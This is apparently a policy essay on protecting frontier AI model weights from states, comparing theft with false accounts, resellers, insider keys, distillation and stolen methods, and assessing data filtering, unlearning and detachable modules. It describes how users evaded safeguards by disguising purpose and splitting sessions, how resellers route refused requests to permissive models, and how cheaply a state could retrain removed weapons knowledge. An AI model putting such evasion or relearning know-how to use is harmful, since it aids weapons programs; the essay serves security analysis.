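If states steal models mainly for general advantage, strong security is already overdue for some models. Unreleased models that speed up AI research would need it most urgently, regardless of how they score on biology tests. A developer would raise security as its lead over freely available models grew, because a thief would have more to gain. It could relax security somewhat once an open-weight developer caught up.

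If the weapons risk is the reason to pay for the strongest protection, a developer could wait longer before putting a model under it, but would still have to start building it years ahead. Thieves with other motives make waiting riskier. A foreign service that broke into the company's network to follow its research may still be there when the first weapons-capable model finishes training, and could then take the model without a new operation. The developer would have to find such intruders before training began.

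The two accounts give different answers for specialized models. A model that writes excellent software and speeds up AI research, but has learned almost no biology or chemistry, would need very strong protection if the concern is general advantage and much less if the concern is weapons. The reverse is true for a narrow tool that designs pathogens. It might have little commercial value and attract few thieves, but those few would be the most dangerous. A developer that considered only one concern would leave one of these models badly protected, so it should assess each model for both and apply the stronger protection.

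## What can a state get without stealing weights?

A developer that secures its model's weights perfectly still sells the model's answers to customers. A weapons program could open an account under a false name, buy access from a reseller, or use the login of someone the developer trusts. It could also train its own model on the answers, or steal the research behind the model and build something similar. If these methods gave the program everything it wanted, securing the weights would do little to limit how much the model helps weapons programs.

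### Accounts under false identities

The clearest public case of weapons engineers using an ordinary AI service comes from Yemen. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic does not say whether the cell worked for the Houthi movement, which controls most of the area.

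The cell used Anthropic's coding agent in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another reviewing it and a third doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the cell hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

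Anthropic banned the accounts and found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. But the cell had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the bans could not prevent the cell from using it.

Anthropic describes five other weapons cases, three from China and two from Russia. One Chinese user, whom it links to institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defenses. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and had Claude review each draft as a hostile critic would. The remaining cases involved research on foreign microwave weapons, the purchase of restricted goods for Russian defense customers, and a drone swarm that Anthropic thinks was the work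 of freelancers rather than the Russian state.

All six cases concern conventional weapons, so they are not evidence that a model has crossed a CBRN threshold. But they show how a model can help people who already have expertise. The engineers who built the weapons had the hardware and knew how to use it, and Claude mainly let them work faster and with fewer programmers. Under Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold, greatly speeding up an existing program was one of the ways a model could help a state.

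The biological cases are closer to that threshold. Anthropic describes five, without alleging that the scientists meant any harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the filters on stronger models blocked this work. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In two other cases, researchers in state-supported programs used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts exploring new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

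This is a serious weakness if the user is a state. An expert can ask for each piece of a project in terms that fit legitimate research, without explaining what the pieces are for. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that the company can safely offer such help only to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

All these cases involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic found no use of its stronger Fable or Mythos models for weapons or dangerous biology. That may mean their tighter safeguards work, but a company can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

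### Resellers and proxies

A reseller buys access in bulk and passes on its customers' requests, including those from countries where the developer offers no service. The customer gets the same model with the same filters, but the developer sees the reseller's account instead of the customer. One reseller that Anthropic uncovered served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

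In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with another grant application, this one for research at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, and used a service that does not retain the content of conversations. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days.

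The operator also set up the platform to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. So even if one developer's filters work perfectly, a state can take its blocked questions to another developer's model. The protection the filters provide then depends on how capable the most permissive comparable model is.

Resellers can expose a weapons program's secrets. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they uploaded surveillance data about one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek passed on contained working credentials for a Russian government database. An American company thus saw material that neither the Chinese nor the Russian government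 would have wanted it to see. A program that wants to hide what it is building has good reason to run the model itself.

### Misuse of authorized access

Employees, contractors and business customers may have access that the public doesn't. In April 2026, contractors had a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks. They could not have got that access with a false account. But without the weights, they could not retrain the model or keep using it after Anthropic cut them off.

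How much a state could have learned in those two weeks would have depended on its preparation and on which filters applied to the key. A team with a list of hard technical questions might have got many answers. It could not have relied on the model for a multi-year project unless it kept finding new keys.

Use of a stolen key is hard to spot because it appears to come from a legitimate customer. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, hackers spent roughly three weeks using a key stolen from a victim's software vendors, including to attack other organizations. Anthropic could see the traffic, but it first had to recognize that someone other than the customer was sending it.

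An insider could offer a state more. Developers test versions of their models without safety training, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. Someone with access to such a version could ask it a weapons program's questions without being refused. The only remaining safeguard would be the company's internal monitoring, which might miss a spy who asked a few valuable questions a week among hundreds of ordinary ones.

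### Distillation

In distillation, a company sends many tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include written reasoning are especially useful because the company's model learns the method as well as the result. The company ends up with its own weights, which it can run without monitoring or the original model's filters.

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

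The agencies say the companies sought reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, legal work, customer service and the ability to act as an agent, none of which concerns weapons. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the agencies also argue that distillation strengthens China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. But that argument is about the effects of general ability, and isn't evidence that anyone was trying to extract weapons knowledge.

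Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026, and its totals for five of them give a better idea of the scale.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |
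| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning; in a later campaign, cyber abilities |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Coding data |

In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic attributed a total of 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A legitimate customer running coding agents could plausibly send that many requests, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

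Distillation is also much cheaper than a top-priority theft. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at $20 per million (both invented figures), the answers would have cost about $3 million, compared with a budget of up to $1 billion for RAND's strongest class of attacker. A limit on outgoing data cannot prevent distillation, because the developer sells those answers.

China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on a similar accusation in June (Chen and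 Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

The American evidence has weaknesses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the distillation and present no direct evidence that it directed anyone. The agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which cannot be right because OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until August and September 2025. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it has described specific campaigns in detail, and Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports a separate accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, but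 it is much less clear how much it contributed to any particular model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why that second question is hard. The agencies write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who see no evidence for such claims, and some of them credit the company's own technical innovations. If the agencies are right, K3's results also indicate what distillation fails to transfer. K3 came close to closed models on a general index but fell far behind the best of them in the British and American test on flaws in Chrome.

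Fable's safeguards may explain part of that gap. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Filters that withhold dangerous answers from customers also keep those answers out of a distiller's training data, and the same should apply to answers about pathogens.

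But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation from a frontier model can help another model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning helps with almost every task, so a weapons program could distill the reasoning and then train the resulting model on its own classified data. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports the White House's view that distilled copies fall short of the originals, but a weapons program may still get more use from a weaker model trained on its secrets than from a stronger one without that training.

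The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese researchers with ties to the army and defense industry have already distilled models for other purposes, namely surveillance, public security and cyber operations. The Royal Australian Air Force also lists targeting and autonomous operations. Because Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, the studies that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, and current work is probably more advanced.

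Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. For commercially available models, the US agencies recommend subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. SecureWorld warns that legitimate heavy users may then wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

### Stolen research methods

A state could also steal a developer's methods for making models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These insights include ways to design, train and refine a model, and to run it efficiently.

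Good methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If secret methods are *m* months ahead of what a state could otherwise use, and progress continues at that rate, they cut the computing power it needs by a factor of

2^(*m*/8).

Training methods a year ahead would thus divide the cost of computing by about 2.8, reducing a $300 million training run to about $106 million. Methods two years ahead would divide it by eight. Unlike a stolen model, such methods would also help train later models.

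A state that steals a training method still has to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with stealing weights, which gives the thief a working model at once. China has the chips and engineers to use a better training method, but most states with middling weapons programs don't. Some methods don't need a large training run, however. A technique for refining a finished model, or for organizing its work as an agent, could improve an open-weight model. A poorer state would benefit most from stealing one of these techniques.

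Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in more places. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. The idea behind a training method may be in code, design documents, messages, presentations and the heads of everyone who works with it. Experts at a RAND workshop noted that some of the most important insights, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

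RAND's 2026 study lists 44 ways to obtain a company's insights, six more than its study of weights lists for stealing weights. The additions include questioning employees in casual conversation, recruiting former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and recording what people say or display. The 20 experts who took part were most worried about human intelligence (gathering information through people). They thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

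The main defense is to divide research into compartments so that no employee knows everything. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on these insights from home. Staff would face travel restrictions and might live on site. These measures would badly disrupt AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams. The experts agreed about the disruption but not about whether the added security would justify it.

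The developer may never learn that a method has leaked. An employee who describes a technique over dinner leaves no trace on the company's network, and a rival that later uses the technique could have discovered it independently. A model the rival builds with it has only the safeguards the rival chooses to add.

### What stolen weights would add

Stealing the weights gives a state more than any of these other routes, but for some parts of a weapons program the difference is small.

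| Route | What the state gets | Safeguards that still apply | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false name | Answers from released models | All of them | The requests, though perhaps not who sent them |
| Reseller | The same, possibly from several companies' models | Each company's filters, though the reseller can choose the most permissive | The reseller's account, and sometimes no stored content |
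| Authorized access | Possibly unreleased models | Depends on whose access it is | Activity that looks like a trusted user's |
| Distillation | A weaker model of its own | None after training | The questions, but not the later use |
| Research methods | A better way to build or improve models | None | Possibly nothing |
| Stolen weights | The full model | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them | Nothing after the theft |

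Much of the work in a weapons program looks like ordinary engineering. Staff write control software, search the literature, analyze data, look for suppliers and prepare funding proposals. Anthropic found that the Russian purchasing operation was hard to detect because each request seemed mundane. A state can get most of a model's help with this work through user accounts, so securing the weights will not prevent it.

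A state could probably get much of a model's help with a nuclear program without stealing the weights, because the hardest part of such a program is getting fissile material and equipment. A model might help with the purchasing and engineering, and the program could disguise both as civilian work. But a government would be reluctant to send its secret bomb design calculations to a foreign company.

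Having the full model matters more for designing new biological and chemical weapons. A team might want an AI system to propose a pathogen, study the results of laboratory tests and revise the design over hundreds of rounds. Splitting that work into innocent questions would hide its aim from both the developer and the model, so people would have to connect the answers themselves. The team would also have to reveal its test results to the developer, which could cut off access at any point. With stolen weights, the team could retrain the model on those results and let it work toward the real goal.

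A distilled model offers the same privacy. Whether it is good enough depends on how well distillation transfers performance on the hardest problems. The Chrome results suggest that it transfers this performance poorly, but one test on cyberattacks is weak evidence about biology. A developer could learn more by distilling its own model, removing the refusals from both models and comparing them on its weapons tests.

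Securing the weights does not by itself stop a state from using the model to help its weapons programs, but it limits the most dangerous form of that help. It also becomes more useful as the other ways of getting help become harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state with the stolen weights would do an expected $10 billion of harm a month. Without them, it would do $4 billion if the developer checks its customers loosely and $1 billion if it checks them strictly. Preventing the theft would therefore avoid $6 billion of harm a month with loose checks and $9 billion with strict ones.

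| Expected monthly harm | Loose checks on customers | Strict checks on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak weight security (50 percent chance of theft) | $7.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Strong weight security (10 percent chance) | $4.6 billion | $1.9 billion |

Strict checks alone reduce expected harm by $1.5 billion and strong weight security alone reduces it by $2.4 billion, but together they reduce it by $5.1 billion, more than the sum of the two. Strict checks achieve little if the state steals the weights anyway, and they may make the state try harder to steal them. If strict checks raised the chance of theft from 50 to 60 percent while weight security was weak, expected harm would be $6.4 billion, and most of the benefit of the checks would be lost.

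## Can weapons knowledge be removed so that the requirement never applies?

A developer could also try to build a model that lacks the knowledge a weapons program needs. Such a model might stay below the state-level weapons threshold however good it became at other things, and its developer would then not need state-proof security on weapons grounds. The developer could filter dangerous text out of the training data, train a finished model to lose the dangerous knowledge (unlearning), or confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can detach and store elsewhere.

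Researchers have tested these methods on small models, mostly against attackers with modest resources. A state is harder to defend against because it employs people who already have much of the knowledge the model lacks.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter first searched for specialist terms taken from about 24,000 documents on biology related to biological threats. If a document contained at least two of these terms, a small AI classifier decided whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

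The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous work. On the original questions, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

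To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

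Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together out of a model's pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a one-third reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that could help experts. Chen and colleagues left testing whether the effect survives further training for later work.

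They also found that a filter can do well on test documents and badly on real ones. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

A filter that removes whole documents also misses dangerous sentences in harmless documents and discards harmless sentences in dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test on real weapons knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the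 computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with the size of the model. The model became slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects.

An attacker who trains the model directly on medical text can restore the knowledge much faster than the figure of 7,000 suggests. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow this by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model of one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone.

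A broader filter removes more dangerous knowledge but also more useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which removes only biology articles, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. A developer that used the strict filter would have little to sell to hospitals or drug companies. In Anthropic's experiments, overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt model performance in chemistry and biology.

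### Unlearning

Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer can apply it to a finished model. RMU, a method from 2024, trains the model so that dangerous text produces random internal signals while other text produces the usual ones. Another method, circuit breaking, redirects the signals that dangerous text produces.

Such methods seem to hide knowledge more than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia text with no dangerous biology in it quickly disabled circuit breaking. A customer who adapted the model for office work could do the same by accident. The same Wikipedia training did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

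Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Removing individual tokens forced the attacker to use 13 times as much text as the unlearning method RMU did. But removing whole documents, the more common method, raised the amount only by half. They also found that larger models relearned medicine with less text, relative to the computing power of their original training. This trend is worrying because the leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

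### Knowledge in a detachable part

A developer may want to sell access to advanced virology knowledge to vaccine laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. It could train two models, but that would roughly double the cost of training, its largest expense. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a single model with removable modules in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. The developer can then run the model with or without that module.

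The researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model performed about the same as one trained on filtered data, both on the missing subject and on everything else. This took one training run instead of five. The gap between models with and without the removed knowledge widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

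Modules also help with dangerous documents that the developer failed to label. A filter lets these documents through, and the whole model learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method in which unlabeled dangerous text still mostly updated the removable part, because that part had already specialized in the subject.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move dangerous knowledge within a model after training. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The method trains only a few designated experts on dangerous text, and trains the others on general text until their dangerous knowledge decays. It does not change the parts of the model that every token passes through, so any dangerous knowledge stored there might survive.

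| Experiment | Largest model | Knowledge removed | Attempt to restore it by further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to biological threats | 305 million tokens, which the filtered models resisted |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Successful, with 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
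| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a programming language | About 0.5 million tokens, which the model resisted about as well as a filtered one |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, for the result given here | Medicine | Successful, with over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone |

Detaching the knowledge leaves the company with a smaller file to protect. In one of Roland and colleagues' models, each module had about 6 percent as many parameters as the whole. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model's module would be about 120 gigabytes. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy the module in a day and a half, compared with 23 days for the full model. The company would therefore need a much tighter limit for the module, which should be practical if only a few verified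 laboratories use it.

But the module works only with the rest of the model, so the site that serves those laboratories holds a complete weapons-capable model, as does the site where the company trains all the parts together. Both sites would need protection against states, but the sites that serve ordinary customers would not. Data filtering avoids this problem as long as the company never trains an unfiltered version for its own use.

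### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skills

Moonshot has published such a comparison for a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It did so in two late stages of training and kept general programming tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

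| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

In Moonshot's own results, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without them the model would have gained 57 points over its predecessor, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain. Anyone who wants the missing skill can also download DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

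The result does not show that filtering would work equally badly for weapons knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model presumably kept what K3 had learned about security. Hacking is also close to ordinary programming, because understanding a program well helps someone break it. A model can practice attacks on a computer and get the results within seconds, but it cannot practice growing a pathogen in the same way.

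Facts about pathogens may be easier to isolate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of the documents contain it. They say a model can pick up general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, from almost anywhere in the data. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

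This difference helps most against novices, who need to be told facts. A model that helps experts design something new has to reason from material they give it. Moonshot's test is closer to that situation, because the model had the source code and a hint and needed general skill to do the rest.

### What a state could put back

The simplest way to supply missing facts is to put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage that contained each answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passages.

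A weapons program could give a filtered model its own laboratory notes and classified reports. No filter can prevent this, because the developer never had those documents. But the researchers designed the test questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the passage. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can answer questions about a biology passage, not that it can do original research. An experienced virologist draws on thousands of papers, and a model trained on none of them may not identify which detail in a report matters. A state that wanted a research assistant would probably have to train the model further.

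For a government, the computing power to do so is cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and if a state had 1,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second at 30 percent efficiency, training on *D* tokens would take

(6 × 104 × 10⁹ × *D*) / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) seconds.

| Text used for further training | Time on 1,000 chips |
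|---|---|
| 305 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 11 minutes |
| 6.1 billion tokens, 20 times as much | 3.5 hours |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.4 days |

Real training would be slower and would take several attempts, but even if it took ten times as long, it would take only a few weeks. The 1,000 chips would cost a little under $40 million at the price per chip of the cluster that could run Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues similarly write of their own attack that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to carry out 100 training steps could almost certainly carry out thousands.

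O'Brien and colleagues think good training text is the more likely bottleneck. Earlier researchers spent over $200,000 on the dataset and tests they used, and truly dangerous text would take more expertise to write. This might stop a small group, but a state already employs experts who could write it. Much of the text a filter removes was also public, so a state can collect it again with the same kind of classifier the developer used to filter it out. It could also use an unfiltered open-weight model to write more.

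Even if a state could not restore the knowledge, the model could still write software and analyze data for the state's weapons program, much as Claude did for the missile engineers in Yemen. Under Anthropic's CBRN-4, a large enough speed-up would have counted as state-level help. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the model's skill in programming, statistics and scientific reasoning, and few customers would want the resulting model.

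Designing new weapons probably depends on both general reasoning and specialist knowledge. If specialist knowledge matters more, filtering could keep a model well below the threshold until a state retrained it. If reasoning matters more, a highly capable model might pass the threshold with only a small set of papers in its prompt. None of the experiments described here can settle which matters more, because their models could not have designed a weapon even with the missing data. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in those experiments.

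### What removal still achieves

Proponents do not need to show that removal stops every state. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer of defense among several, and Roland and colleagues write that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should be expected to recover some of the removed knowledge. Filtering also makes a leak less harmful. If someone stole a model and published it, thousands of people might download it, but most would have neither the specialist text nor the skill to retrain it.

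Removal could also reduce restrictions on ordinary users. A company whose public model contains little knowledge of dangerous biology has less to block, so it could relax the filters that now block some legitimate questions. It could give verified scientists the missing module or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, access to a database of specialist knowledge that the model can search. A database has an advantage over a module because the weights never contain the knowledge and the company can store the documents separately. But many of those documents would already be public, so a state that stole the weights could build much of the database itself.

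Rathi and Radford's results ease the worry that a filtered model might not recognize a danger it has never read about. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse them twice as often as the unfiltered model. But when whole documents had been removed instead of tokens, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

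Against a state, removal mainly gains time. Without it, the thief's head start is the capability lag *L* minus the month of the theft *t*. If it takes the thief *r* months to restore the missing knowledge, the head start shrinks to

*L* − *t* − *r*.

If open-weight models lag by six months and a state steals the model after two, the theft gives it a four-month head start. A one-month repair to restore the removed knowledge would cut that to three months. A four-month repair would eliminate it, and the state might as well wait for the open model. Removal is therefore most useful when open-weight models are close behind, provided that their developers haven't filtered them too, and it protects a model much less when that model is years ahead.

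A well-prepared state could repair the model very quickly. It could assemble its training text before the theft, practice on open-weight models, and reuse the text on the next model it stole. Methods like Glarou and Jaggi's would make it use more text and computing power, but a twentyfold increase from 11 minutes to three and a half hours doesn't add months. The delay would be longer for a state with few AI engineers or a small, secretive weapons program with disorganized records.

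| Who has the weights | What they could supply themselves | How far removal lowers the security needed on weapons grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Novices and small groups | Public papers, but little judgment about which ones matter | A great deal, if the filter works on large models |
| Skilled criminals or terrorists | Some computing power and perhaps one or two specialists | Somewhat, mainly because good training text is hard to get |
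| A state with a middling program | Experts, laboratory data and enough chips | A little, depending on how long the repair takes |
| A leading power | All of these, and experienced AI researchers | Hardly at all |

Removal therefore works best against the people whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. A developer could reasonably accept weaker security against novices for a filtered model, as long as the model had no other dangerous abilities. It would be a mistake to accept weaker security against states just because the model did poorly on a weapons test, since the test measures the model before a thief has retrained it. To claim that a filtered model is still below the state-level threshold, the developer would have to have weapons experts and AI engineers retrain it for several months on billions of tokens of specialist text, and then test it again.

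## Should weapons-capable models be secret by law?

A state that steals a filtered model can probably retrain it, so the weights still need protection. Most developers' promises to protect them are voluntary, but a government could make such models secret by law. Every developer in the country would then have to guard them, and anyone who shared one could go to prison. The United States has had a similar law for nuclear weapons since 1946.

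### The born-secret rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides that they should. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress named the category Restricted Data and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies. The 1954 definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies it, as it has done with most of the physics of power reactors.

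Officials interpreted "all data" to include what private citizens work out for themselves. In the early 1970s KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, wanted to produce energy by fusing hydrogen with lasers. The government considered parts of this work Restricted Data because the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb. KMS was paying for the research itself, but had to sign a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission and follow government secrecy rules to continue. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government also classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976.

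Someone who passes on Restricted Data can face life in prison if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years if they merely have reason to believe it will do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government used the rule to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together from open sources how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to publish his account to show that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of a debate it was entitled to join. The department accepted that much of the information was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had yet published together.

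Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against the article in March. American courts very rarely issue prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance. Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help "a medium size nation to move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon". Anthropic later used much the same standard for CBRN-4. Warren also reasoned that wrongly forbidding the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

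The magazine appealed. Its editors refused to apply for security clearances, so they could not read the secret evidence filed in their own case. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions from public sources. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The injunction had delayed it by about half a year. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make privately produced information secret from the moment it is created.

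### Could model weights be Restricted Data?

A model's answers are easier to classify than its weights. If an answer reveals an undisclosed bomb design, Zhang and Henderson think the developer may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the design from public sources, as Morland did. Explaining fission would be legal, because the government declassified that information long ago.

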